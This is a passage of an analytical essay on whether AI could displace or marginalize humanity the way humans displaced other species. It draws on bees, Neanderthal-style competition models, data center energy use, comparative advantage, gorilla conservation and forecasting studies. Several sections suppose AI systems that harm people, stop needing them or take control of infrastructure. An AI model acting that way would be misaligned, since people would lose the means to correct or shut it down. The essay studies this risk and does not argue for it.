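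One essayist who expects humans and AI to coexist imagines scholarly bees in 10,000 BC who notice that humans are becoming powerful and worry that they will subjugate or exterminate bees. The essayist thinks the bees would be right to see some danger but would exaggerate it. If they understood pollination, they could work out that humans would have a reason to help bees thrive. Similarly, an AI might look after people because of something they do for it or might do later. The essayist concedes that this could amount to farming people, but doesn't consider that a catastrophe.

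Human dependence on bees has only partly protected them. About three-quarters of the world's leading food crops depend at least partly on animal pollinators, and people have long known that bees matter. Yet people have plowed up much of the land where wild bees nested and fed, sprayed the bees with insecticides and spread diseases among them. The rusty patched bumblebee, once common in the eastern and midwestern United States, has vanished from most of its former range. Honeybees have fared much better, because beekeepers breed them and replace the colonies that die. California's almond growers rent well over a million hives every spring.

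Farmers can harm wild bees they know they need, because each farmer bears only part of the loss. Suppose spraying saves a farmer $1,000 but kills bees whose pollination was worth $5,000, split evenly among twenty farms. His share of the loss is $250, so he sprays. If all twenty farmers do the same, each saves $1,000 and loses $5,000. Richards and colleagues write about a single superintelligence that would recognize that it needs people. If there were many AI systems working for rival companies and governments, each might harm people a little for its own advantage, even though all of them needed people.

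An AI that needed people might not need all of them, just as almond growers need honeybees but not every species of bumblebee. If running its supply chain took 100 million people, a number made up for illustration, that would be just over 1% of the world's population. Those workers would need farmers, doctors and teachers, so the total would be higher, but it could still be far below eight billion.

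### How much of the supply chain needs people

In 2026, the supply chain from mine to data center cannot run without people. Driverless trucks carry ore at some large mines, but mechanics service them. Automated overhead vehicles move silicon wafers around the most modern chip factories, where engineers install and repair the equipment. The most advanced chips require machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells commercially, and each machine contains more than 100,000 parts. Computers control much of the power grid, but crews repair the lines after storms, and technicians replace failed hardware in data centers.

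An AI would have to replace people at every essential step, because one missing part can hold up everything else. This is a good argument for Richards and colleagues' view that independence is a long way off. They also argued in 2023 that robotics was unlikely to keep pace with AI, since software can be copied almost instantly but each robot has to be built. Several companies have since shown humanoid robots working in factories, but these are mostly the companies' own demonstrations, and moving parts at a familiar workstation is much easier than repairing a flooded substation.

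Automation has gone further in AI research, most of which takes place on computers. Developers say their systems now write much of their code and do a growing share of the research. But the companies choose what to count, and outsiders have had few chances to check the results. An AI that designed its own successor would still need people to build the data center, but it might also design better robots, which could speed up the automation of physical work.

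An AI could also survive without people before it had a complete supply chain, if its existing equipment lasted until it had built one. If 9% of its chips failed every year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after seven years. At that rate, an AI that could build capable robots in three years would have time to spare. But it would need electricity throughout, and most power grids would probably fail within weeks if nobody maintained them. So people's protection depends on how quickly an AI could replace them as well as on how much it needs them today.

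One critic of Richards and colleagues agrees that AI seems far from being able to sustain itself, but doesn't find this very comforting, because governments have economic and military reasons to give AI systems more and more authority over infrastructure. AI systems might still need people after people had handed over control, and would then keep them as a resource. On this view, AI's dependence on people can delay their extinction but still leave them marginalized.

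The checkpoints may not help much, either. Anyone could see tractors replacing horses, and the government counted both, but farmers had no reason to stop. People would have a strong reason to stop their own replacement, and they could pass laws against it. But each step would save money for some company, and a country that refused to take that step might fall behind one that did.

### Institutions that need people

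People also get some protection because human institutions depend on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they can't function without human work and thought. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but they also benefit simply from being needed. Employers that need workers have to pay them, which gives the workers money to spend on what they want. In the United States, labor's share of economic output has stayed at around 60% for over a century.

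A government that depends on its citizens' taxes likewise has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. It also needs soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, which get much of their income from sources such as oil. These states need their citizens less, and they can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. AI could put most governments in a similar position by producing the wealth and doing the work of officials, soldiers and police. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and 20% from taxes on AI companies. A general strike would threaten 80% of its revenue, but only 20% if the shares were reversed.

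Kulveit and colleagues see a similar safeguard in culture. A belief that ruined the communities that held it has tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could keep such a belief in circulation by themselves, it could go on harming people without dying out.

None of this requires an AI to seek power, because competition pushes companies and governments to hand over work and decisions to AI, as Hendrycks also argues. Fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would rely on a government that had much less reason to listen to them.

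Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people may become richer while their share of economic influence shrinks, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs. They think absolute disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes calling the loss of influence an existential catastrophe only if people permanently lose the means to challenge decisions and revise how AI is used. A town that lets software run its buses hasn't lost control if the council can still change the timetable or cancel the contract.

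### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) questions whether humans were ever in control. It argues that an individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but that societies rarely unite this way. AI systems in China and America seem just as unlikely to collude against humans, so checks and balances should continue.

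The danger Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require a conspiracy among AI systems, which rivalry between them might well prevent. Farmers replaced horses without colluding, because they competed with one another and each saved money by buying a tractor. A better reason for optimism is that many people already live well without being economically useful. Retired people in rich countries receive pensions and medical care though few employers need them. But they can vote, and they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, so it's hard to say how well they would do if governments no longer needed any workers.

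*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that humanity as a whole would not become poor, because people own the companies, land and machines and could have AI systems invest the proceeds for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the computers, and governments could tax whatever was left. A few people would probably end up with most of the power. The essay's rough guess is that this, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power to AI systems that do what they are meant to do. It adds that a gradual process would give people time to understand it and respond.

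Defenders of Kulveit and colleagues reply that owning something on paper doesn't guarantee control over it. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but he has little say in how the government spends it. Critics answer that British kings gave up their powers after civil war, revolution and an execution, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. Someone who loses her savings today can usually go back to work, but she couldn't if nobody needed human workers.

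This objection is a reason to think humans as a species are less likely to lose control to AI. It is much less reassuring for people who own little. A small group of owners could marginalize most of them as badly as AI systems could, although the owners would at least be human and might share what they had.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' leave out resistance and social conflict. In their scenario, feedback only ever makes the danger worse. Jedlička thinks people would react to what they expected AI to do, perhaps long before it happened, much as customers can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. The reaction could slow AI down, change its course or cause serious upheaval of its own.

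He is right that this makes people very different from horses, and Kulveit and colleagues probably underestimate how much opposition there would be. They do consider whether people would notice and organize, but worry that AI-equipped security forces could stop protests before they had any effect. Much then depends on when people resist. A strike by electricians could shut down data centers in 2026, but it would achieve little once robots could do the electricians' work.

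## Would AI and humans compete for the same resources?

A data center needs electricity, cooling and chips, while a person needs food, drinking water and somewhere to live. Some critics of the second species argument think these needs overlap too little for AI and humans to compete, and that the comparison with Neanderthals and island birds therefore fails.

Richards and colleagues hold that one species exterminates another by competing with it for resources, by hunting or overusing it, or by changing the environment until the other can no longer live there. They wrote in 2023 that none of these applied to AI "as it stands". People supply AI with its resources, so the two are not rivals. AI can't physically hunt anyone. It could kill huge numbers of people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but people would have a chance to stop governments from building such systems. AI's effect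 on the climate depends on how many data centers people build and how they power them.

The list leaves out diseases such as squirrelpox, though AI systems carry no germs. The claim about resources is weaker. AI competes with people for a resource if AI's use of it leaves less for them, no matter who supplies it. Similarly, a farmer supplies his cattle with water, but in a drought the cattle and his family still depend on the same well.

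### How little overlap is enough

In the equations used earlier for Neanderthals, each *H. sapiens* took as much of the Neanderthals' food as another Neanderthal would have. The more general Lotka–Volterra equations, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s, allow for species that share only part of what they need. For humans and AI, they are:

d*H*/d*t* = *r*ₕ*H*(1 − (*H* + *αA*)/*K*ₕ)

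d*A*/d*t* = *r*ₐ*A*(1 − (*A* + *βH*)/*K*ₐ)

*H* and *A* are the sizes of the human and AI populations, and the left-hand sides are how fast they change over time *t*. As before, each *r* is a growth rate when resources are plentiful, and each *K*, or carrying capacity, is the largest population the resources could support without the other population. Each unit of AI uses up *α* units of human carrying capacity, and each unit of humans uses up *β* units of AI carrying capacity.

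Suppose the carrying capacity is 100 for humans and 1,000 for AI. If *α* and *β* are both 0.05, a full population of AI uses up 0.05 × 1,000, or 50, of the 100 units available to humans. Both survive, with AI at just under 1,000 and humans at about 50. If *α* and *β* are both 0.2, AI would use up 200 units, twice what is available, and humans die out.

Humans survive in this model only if *α* is smaller than *K*ₕ/*K*ₐ, which is 0.1 here. If AI could become a hundred times as numerous as humans instead of ten, the limit would be 0.01. A small overlap therefore does not protect humans against a newcomer that can become very numerous, as software can. Exclusion would still be gradual. If the human population can grow by at most 1% a year and *α* is 0.2, it takes about forty years to halve once AI has reached its full size.

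The model treats both carrying capacities as fixed, but people have raised their own many times, for example by breeding better crops, and AI might help them raise it further. The model also leaves out decisions, though people who noticed that they were losing land or power could limit the number of data centers.

The equations also leave out AI's need for human labor. Suppose AI can't exceed ten units for every unit of humans, because people have to maintain it. With *α* at 0.2, AI at that limit uses up the capacity for two more units of humans for every unit that exists. AI's dependence on people therefore prevents their extinction, but their population still falls to a third of its original size.

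### Exclusion in the laboratory and the wild

Competitive exclusion is easiest to see in a laboratory. In the 1930s, the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, on the same food. Each did well alone, but when he put them together, one died out. Such clear cases are harder to find outdoors. Dozens of plankton species can live in one lake, although they all need the same few nutrients.

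According to *Species coexistence in a changing world*, the outcome of competition depends on niche differences and fitness differences, where fitness means a species' average competitive strength. Niche differences hold back a species that becomes common and help one that becomes rare. Deep-rooted plants, for instance, mostly run short of deep water and leave the water near the surface to their neighbours. Two species coexist if the effect of their niche differences outweighs the stronger competitor's advantage.

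An experiment with yeast and a bacterium suggests that how numerous each competitor can become matters more than how much they share, as in the example of humans and AI. *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability* measured how large a population each strain reached when it grew alone, and used the ratio of the two sizes as the fitness difference. That ratio explained 48% of the variation in how strongly the strains coexisted, while niche overlap explained only 8.5%. But people, unlike microbes in a laboratory, can change the rules of the competition.

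Simple models probably also predict exclusion too often. *Functional traits and phenotypic plasticity modulate species coexistence across contrasting climatic conditions* estimated how strongly various plants compete and calculated which of 1,012 combinations of three to twenty species could live together indefinitely. Few of the combinations could, yet an ordinary meadow may hold dozens of species. *Coexistence research requires more interdisciplinary communication* lists many possible reasons for this mismatch, including changing conditions, animal behaviour and the effects of other species. For example, a predator that eats mostly the most common species can keep that species from crowding out the rest.

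The equations are therefore better evidence that a partial overlap in resource needs could be fatal than that it usually is. This is consistent with how invasive species rarely exterminate native ones by competition alone.

### Losing a habitat to a species with different needs

The Xerces blue butterfly lived on the sand dunes of San Francisco, where its caterpillars fed on lupines and similar wild plants. Nobody in the city wanted those plants for food, but people built streets and houses over the dunes, and the butterfly died out in the early 1940s. Farmers plowed up nearly all of the tallgrass prairie in the American Midwest, destroying the nesting sites of birds that had never competed with them for food. Clearing land for farms and towns is now one of the main threats to wild species.

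In the equations, *α* also covers this kind of harm. It measures how much one population reduces what another can live on, for any reason, so it can be high even if their diets have nothing in common. A house on a dune leaves no room for lupines, and a solar farm that powers a data center can take a wheat field completely out of production.

So AI's different needs only partly protect people. Unlike the butterfly, people also have the protection of owning the land and making the laws about its use. A town council can refuse to let a company build a data center, and a farmer can refuse to sell.

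### AI's use of electricity, land and water

AI still uses a small share of the world's resources. Data centers consumed 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.5% of world demand, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency expects them to consume 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3% of world demand, slightly more than Japan uses today. These figures include data centers that mostly handle email, video and other ordinary computing. Electricity use by data centers built mainly for AI grew by 50% in 2025, and the agency expects it to triple by 2030.

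AI's total energy consumption is rising even though each task takes much less energy than before. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But many more people now use AI, and some newer uses, such as making videos or running agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. In the equations, *A* has grown faster than *α* has fallen.

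Doubling in five years means growing by about 14% a year. If data centers' electricity use kept growing at that rate and all other use grew by 3% a year, data centers would reach half of the world total in the 2060s. The IEA does not project this, and shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections are already slowing construction. But while growth is this fast, data centers' small share today is weak evidence that their share will still be small in forty years.

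AI's use of land is smaller still. At about 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, solar farms supplying all the electricity that the IEA expects data centers to use in 2030 would cover about 11,000 square kilometres. That is roughly the size of Jamaica, or less than 0.01% of the world's land. The data centers themselves would take up far less. Data centers also use hundreds of billions of litres of water a year, including the water used to generate their power, but this is well under 0.1% of the roughly 4,000 trillion litres that people withdraw each year, mostly for farming.

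The effects can be much larger in a single town or country. Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the water in the small city of The Dalles, Oregon, in 2021. Data centers used about a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023. In Prince William County, Virginia, residents went to court over a plan to put data centers on about 2,000 acres beside a Civil War battlefield. In Britain, the 140 proposed data center schemes could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers may never build many of them.

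More demand from data centers doesn't always leave other customers worse off. The IEA points out that a large new customer can lower prices by sharing the fixed costs if the grid has power to spare, but can raise them if supply is tight.

AI could also harm people by changing their environment, as Richards and colleagues say other species have done. The IEA expects data centers to cause about 2% of the electricity sector's carbon emissions in 2035. Over a longer period, heat might matter more, since nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. If computers ran on nuclear power and used as much energy as 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, they would warm the planet roughly as much as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. That much energy is about 11,000 times what data centers are likely to use in 2030. It is far more than anyone plans to use, but if data centers'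 energy use grew 14% a year, it would reach that level in about seventy years.

### Trading with a more capable partner

An AI that wanted more land and energy might still do better by trading with people than by taking what they have. The economics writer Noah Smith makes this argument in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. It rests on comparative advantage, the principle that explains why a lawyer who types fast can still gain by leaving the typing to her assistant. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can do either $1,000 worth of medicine or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, and a human doctor can do $200 worth of medicine in the same time. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but using it to see patients means giving up $2,000 worth of engineering for $1,000 worth of medicine, so it makes more sense for the human to see them.

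Making AI cheaper or more plentiful doesn't by itself defeat this argument, because as long as AI is limited at all, someone has to choose what to use it for. But Smith stresses that the limit must be one that doesn't apply to people, such as computing power, since human brains don't run on chips. Energy doesn't qualify because people need it too. If energy were the only limit on AI, its owners might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or food. He compares this to the Colorado River, where large farms take most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. He expects governments to step in before people starve, and favours some legal limit on the land and energy that data centers can use.

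Ecologists would call it a niche difference if AI and humans were limited by different resources. If AI runs short of chips first, it stops growing while there is still plenty of energy for people, much as a deep-rooted plant leaves water for its neighbours. But if chips become easy to make, AI keeps growing until it runs short of something people also need.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people enough to live on, just as it didn't for working horses. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* illustrates this with a standard economic model, *Y* = *TL*^*a* *M*^*b* *W*^*c*. Output *Y* depends on technology *T*, labor *L* (by people or AI), machines and buildings *M*, and land *W*. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* are positive and add up to 1. A worker's wage is the extra output from one more worker, or *aY*/*L*. If AI multiplies both *L* and *M* by some number *m*,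 while land and technology stay fixed, wages change by a factor of *m*^(−*c*). If *c* is 0.1 (an invented value), a thousandfold increase in *L* and *M* cuts wages roughly in half.

Better technology could more than make up for this, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. But the essay assumes that technology can't improve forever, while land will always be scarce. Its guess is that human wages have about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within twenty years and a two-in-three chance within a century. In the past, wages could not stay that low, because workers starved and employers had to pay more for those who were left. If AI systems can replace the missing workers, employers will not have to raise wages.

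The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar result with a different model, in which wages approach the cost of the computing power that would do the same work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds that moving around and handling objects may take so much computing power that people keep such jobs for a long time. *AGI will not make labor worthless* is more optimistic because people and AI are good at different things and can specialize. But it concedes that trade doesn't guarantee higher wages.

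People can also live on income other than wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, because they will have investment income. They founded a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but it may well be right for anyone who owns enough. Relying on investments makes people's safety depend heavily on whether others respect their property.

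Trade offers humans little protection against losing resources to AI. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage didn't guarantee that Europeans would grow richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because the Native Americans' labor wasn't necessarily worth more than the land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that in the theory, each side gains compared with being left alone, which assumes that it can choose to be left alone. If England had conquered Portugal, England's ruler would still have wanted an efficient division of labor, but the Portuguese might have got nothing from it. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that an AI will trade with people who already have some guaranteed protection, but that trade gives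 no extra security to those who don't.

People have an advantage over many animals because they can negotiate. In a debate under *Comparative advantage and AI*, one side argues that trade usually fails because the parties can't coordinate, not because one is stronger. People can't make a deal with mosquitoes, but they can make offers and keep promises, and an AI could understand them. The other side replies that a superintelligent AI might still find that killing people takes less time and fewer resources than negotiating with them.

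An AI might give up very little by leaving people alone. Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and that 800 gigawatts would be enough to run every human body. He compares sparing that light to a man with $170 billion giving away $77, and says the man's wealth alone won't make him do it. The argument assumes an AI that wants all the energy it can get, which is far from certain. But if that assumption is right, people's survival would depend on whether the AI cared about them at all, because an AI that didn't would not give up even a trivial amount of energy for them.

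### How close is AI's niche to ours?

The reader who asked Freitas-Groff about hominins suggested that AI would compete with people more closely than people competed with elephants or mammoths. That could still mean little competition, since mammoths ate mostly grass. Mammoths died out despite occupying a different niche from people, but people hunted them for food, and AI has no reason to do that to people. Neanderthals and *H. sapiens* are a better test of what close competition does, because they hunted many of the same animals.

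AI overlaps most with people in the work it does. Most people live on what they or their relatives earn, so an AI that does their jobs for less can take away their livelihood without using any food. The overlap, *α*, is close to zero at present if we measure it by physical needs, but measured by paid work it could approach 1 for people with no other income, as it did in the equations for Neanderthals.

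But an AI that takes over someone's job may produce more than the worker did, and a government can tax the proceeds and pay the worker a pension. By contrast, when *H. sapiens* ate a deer, less meat was left for rival hunters. The claim that AI's niche is close to ours is right about jobs, but the first effect of that overlap would be to make more people depend on whoever controlled the AI. Their survival would be at risk if those in control stopped sharing what it produced, or if AI's own need for land and energy grew until too little was left to share.

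## What becomes of displaced species that survive?

Most species that met humans still exist, but few live as they did before. A jaguar may have lost much of its range, a gorilla may live in a guarded park, a hen belongs to a farmer, and a city rat eats what people throw away. People who depended on whoever controlled AI could end up in any of these positions, some far better than others.

### Fewer animals in less space

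In the Caatinga, a dry forest region of Brazil, 37 of 51 mammal species have lost more than half of their former range. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* compares the mammals now present at 73 sites with those that models predict would have lived there historically. The combined weight of one animal from each medium-sized or large species at an average site has fallen from an estimated 390 kilograms to 90, largely because the biggest species have gone. The models may place some animals where they never lived, so the true loss could be smaller.

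People and their animals outweigh wild mammals by about nineteen to one. According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), humans make up 36% of the total weight of all mammals, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals, including whales, 5%. The underlying study had population counts for only about 6% of wild land mammal species and estimated the rest with a statistical model, though the counted species make up most of the weight.

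Santini and colleagues, who criticised that study, multiplied local animal densities by the size of each species' range. They got 55 million tonnes for just 158 land species, compared with the study's 20 million for all land species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answer in *Reply to Santini et al* that researchers mostly count animals where they are common, so this method overestimates their numbers. It would imply that eastern grey kangaroos outnumber people in Australia twenty to one. The reply is convincing, but even the higher estimate would only raise the wild share from 5% to about 8%.

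It is much harder to say how far wild mammals have fallen, because nobody knows the starting point well. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) estimates that their total weight dropped from about 200 million tonnes in 1850 to 60 million. Our World in Data uses Barnosky's estimate that land mammals alone weighed about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that people who repeat such figures have largely ignored how uncertain they are. The genetic study of 139 surviving species mentioned earlier, *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, includes an alternative calculation that gives about 18 billion tonnes, or 150 times Barnosky's figure. That would mean about 140 tonnes of large mammals per square kilometre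 of ice-free land, several times what the richest African parks hold today, so it is probably far too high.

Humans and their livestock have multiplied mostly by using fossil fuels, fertilizer and better crops, which wild animals had never used. Our World in Data estimates that humans and livestock weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850 and have since gained more than 800 million, while wild land mammals have lost about 30 million. A newcomer can therefore live mostly on new resources and still leave the incumbents with less, as AI might if it built its own power plants.

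### Gorillas and condors

Mountain gorillas are the usual example of a species whose fate depends on humans, and their numbers are rising. The latest complete count is 1,063, which Virunga National Park's *A recent survey shows continued growth among the world’s last remaining population* divides into 604 in the Virunga Massif and 459 in the Bwindi-Sarambwe forests. The censuses date from 2015 and 2018, and Guschanski warns in *We don’t know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild* that the figures may not be accurate. A Ugandan official told Xinhua that preliminary results from a new census show further growth (*Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts*, 2026).

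In the 1980s there were fewer than 620 mountain gorillas. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) credits their recovery to decades of work by park staff, vets, local communities and three neighbouring governments. It gives the gorillas a recovery score of only 25%, where 100% would mean healthy populations across their historical range, and warns that the gains could quickly reverse if protection stopped.

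Grauer's gorillas, a closely related subspecies in the Democratic Republic of Congo, have declined by roughly 60% in about 20 years, and fewer than 7,000 remain. Armed conflict, mining and deforestation have ruined much of their habitat, but their numbers have held steady in a few forests that local communities manage. The two kinds of gorilla have fared differently mostly because of what people did around them. This is what Bostrom means when he says the fate of gorillas depends on humans.

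The California condor, one of the few giant scavenging birds in North America to outlive the mammoths, later came close to extinction itself. In 1987 biologists caught the last wild one, and all 27 condors left in the world were then in captivity. Zoos bred them and released their young, and there are now more than 500, most of them in the wild. The wild birds still eat carcasses that contain fragments of lead bullets, so field workers regularly recapture them, test their blood and treat the poisoned ones. Without this care, the wild population would probably shrink again.

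### Chickens and rats

By numbers, the chicken is one of the most successful birds in history. More than 20 billion are alive at any time. Our World in Data estimates that poultry make up 71% of the weight of all birds, although the figure could be from 56% to 86% because counts of wild birds are poor.

Chickens are numerous, but few people would envy their lives. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014), in *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005*, raised old and new breeds on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 birds weighed 0.9 kilograms and the 2005 birds 4.2. Their legs have not kept up with this growth. When Knowles and colleagues (2008), in *Leg disorders in broiler chickens*, examined 51,000 British birds at about 40 days old, nearly 28% walked badly and 3% could hardly walk. Farmers keep so many chickens because people want cheap meat, so the size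 of the population measures demand for chicken, not how well the birds live. A forecast of AI's effects that counted only living humans would also leave out how well they lived.

Rats do well in cities even though people try to kill them. Auerbach (2014), in *Does New York City really have as many rats as people?*, compared rat complaints from two periods. Less overlap between the addresses in the two periods implied more infested addresses that nobody had reported. He estimated that rats lived on about 40,500 of the city's lots. Assuming 50 rats per lot, he put the total at about 2 million, but the 50 is a rough guess, so the total is uncertain too.

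Rats survive in New York because wiping them out would cost more than New Yorkers will pay. The Canadian province of Alberta has kept itself almost free of rats since the 1950s by paying for patrols along its border. People who lived on resources that AI systems left unguarded would likewise be safe only while keeping them out took more effort than it was worth, and they would become less safe as the systems got better at guarding things.

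### Why people protected other species

In recent decades, conservation has probably prevented more bird and mammal extinctions than have occurred. *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?* (Bolam et al., 2021) asked experts how likely it was that endangered species would have died out without help. It concludes that conservation prevented 21–32 bird and 7–16 mammal extinctions after 1993. Fifteen species died out or probably did in that time, so there would have been about three to four times as many losses without conservation. Nobody can observe what would have happened without help, so the estimate depends on judgement, and conservationists may overrate their own work. *The positive impact of conservation action* (Langhammer et al., 2024) relied more on direct comparisons. It pooled 186 studies and found that conservation improved matters, or at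 least slowed the decline, in about two-thirds of cases.

Money explains part of this. Uganda charges foreign tourists $600 to track gorillas, recently reduced from $800. The head of its wildlife authority says in allAfrica's *Uganda: UWA Cuts Gorilla Tracking Fees* that conservation can't succeed unless nearby communities benefit. A gorilla that brings in money is in a similar position to a working horse before the tractor. But tourism can also harm the gorillas. allAfrica's *Uganda: Gorilla Tourism At Risk* describes an assessment that raised concerns about their stress levels and about attempts to herd them towards places convenient for tourists.

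But people spent decades and millions of dollars on condors, with no financial return, because some of them cared about the birds and a law required the government to act. This is the best evidence in the species record for a hopeful view of AI, because it shows that a dominant species can come to value others that are no use to it. Carlsmith feels that sharing a world with very different minds is enough for "a seed of sympathy", but he asks whether AIs would feel the same about people. Human sympathy for animals may have grown out of feelings that evolved for children and companions. An AI would have no such feelings unless its training happened to produce them or developers managed to put them there.

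Protection can also be cheap. *Financial Costs of Meeting Global Biodiversity Conservation Targets* (McCarthy et al., 2012) estimated that protecting all the most important land sites for wildlife would cost about $76 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of world output at the time. Improving the prospects of every threatened bird species would have cost about $1 billion, and governments and donors were paying only 12% of that. People care about birds and could easily have afforded the rest, but they didn't pay it, like the rich man in Yudkowsky's comparison.

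For most animals, help also came very late. About half of the large mammal species had died out before anyone founded a national park. Countries banned commercial hunting of great whales about 40 years ago, after whalers had killed most of them. The Weizmann Institute of Science estimates that the total mass of marine mammals is still only about 30% of what it was in 1850.

*Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported* (Guénard et al., 2025) examined about 14,600 conservation projects and found that they had neglected nearly 94% of threatened species. Large mammals and birds received the most support. An AI might favour humans because its training data would be full of them, but the dung beetles that died out with the mammoths had no such appeal to people.

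The protected animals have no say in any of this. The Los Angeles Times' *Reintroduced Grauer's gorilla is raising baby in Central African national park* (2026) describes Lulingu, whom rangers and vets rescued from traffickers when she was 18 months old. She grew up in a sanctuary, and its staff later released her near Mt. Tshiaberimu, where she has now had a baby. This was surely good for her, but people decided where she would live and which gorillas she would meet, partly because a tiny population there needed new breeding animals.

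### Populations that outlast their prospects

A population can survive for generations after its extinction has become inevitable. The northern white rhinoceros is down to two females, both in Kenya. The last male died in 2018, so the subspecies will die out with them unless scientists can produce calves from frozen sperm and surrogate mothers.

The eight gorillas of Mt. Tshiaberimu were in a milder version of this position. They were cut off from all others, and Gorilla Journal (2025) reports that they would eventually have died out unless people moved new gorillas in. One reason is inbreeding. A population of *N* animals that mate at random keeps a share (1 − 1/(2*N*))^*t* of its original genetic variety after *t* generations. Eight gorillas would keep 52% after ten generations, or about 200 years. Real gorillas lose it faster because a few males father most of the young. For much of that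 time, the group would still produce babies and show no obvious sign of trouble.

The same delay affects whole communities of species. In *Time Lag between Deforestation and Bird Extinction in Tropical Forest Fragments*, Brooks, Pimm and Oyugi (1999) studied patches of Kenyan forest isolated by clearing and estimated that a 1,000-hectare patch takes about 50 years to lose half of the bird species it will eventually lose. At that rate, a quarter of the species it will eventually lose would still live there after a century.

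Extinction rates from recent cases therefore understate the long-run rate. For people, the delay would matter most if they lost control of land or energy they needed and could not get it back. They might then survive for centuries before dying out, which a forecast of extinction within fifty years would not capture. The delay also leaves time for a rescue, but the gorillas on Mt. Tshiaberimu depended for theirs on conservationists, who raised their number from eight to twelve.

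### Which outcomes would marginalize humans?

Humans would be marginalized if they survived but could no longer refuse or reverse what AI systems, or the owners of those systems, did with the world. This would be true no matter how much better they lived than people do today. People whom AI systems gave good food, medicine and a large territory would still be in the position of the mountain gorillas if they could not leave the territory, enlarge it or stop the AI systems from moving them. Billions of people whom AI systems kept for some use would be closer to chickens, and small groups who lived on leftovers would be closer to rats.

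A smaller share of the world's wealth would not by itself mean that humans had been marginalized. If AI systems produced 95% of everything but people could still tax them, shut them down and replace them, humans would have been displaced from most of the economy without being marginalized. A smaller population would not count as marginalization either if people had chosen to have fewer children.

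The hardest case is when people keep the legal right to switch AI systems off but would starve if they used it. They would still have some control if they could, within a few years, rebuild farms and power grids that worked without AI, but very little if nobody remembered how.

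## How much weight should this reference class carry in a forecast?

Two people who know the same facts about AI can make very different forecasts if one starts from the extinction of the mammoths and the other from how slowly the world usually changes. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought such forecasters together and asked them to work out why they disagreed. Much of their disagreement was about whether AI would resemble a newly arrived species this century.

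### The 2022 tournament and the 2023 study

The institute had run a larger forecasting tournament from June to October 2022. It included specialists in AI and other global dangers, and *superforecasters*, who are generalists with an accurate record on short-term questions. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median AI expert gave 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some critics thought this was because the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments about AI.

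Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested that explanation in the 2023 study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited eleven "skeptics" and eleven "concerned" participants. The skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. For eight weeks the two groups argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each person had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

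The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse that kept either the human population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people lived comfortably under AI control would not count, so the forecasts are little help in estimating how likely marginalization is.

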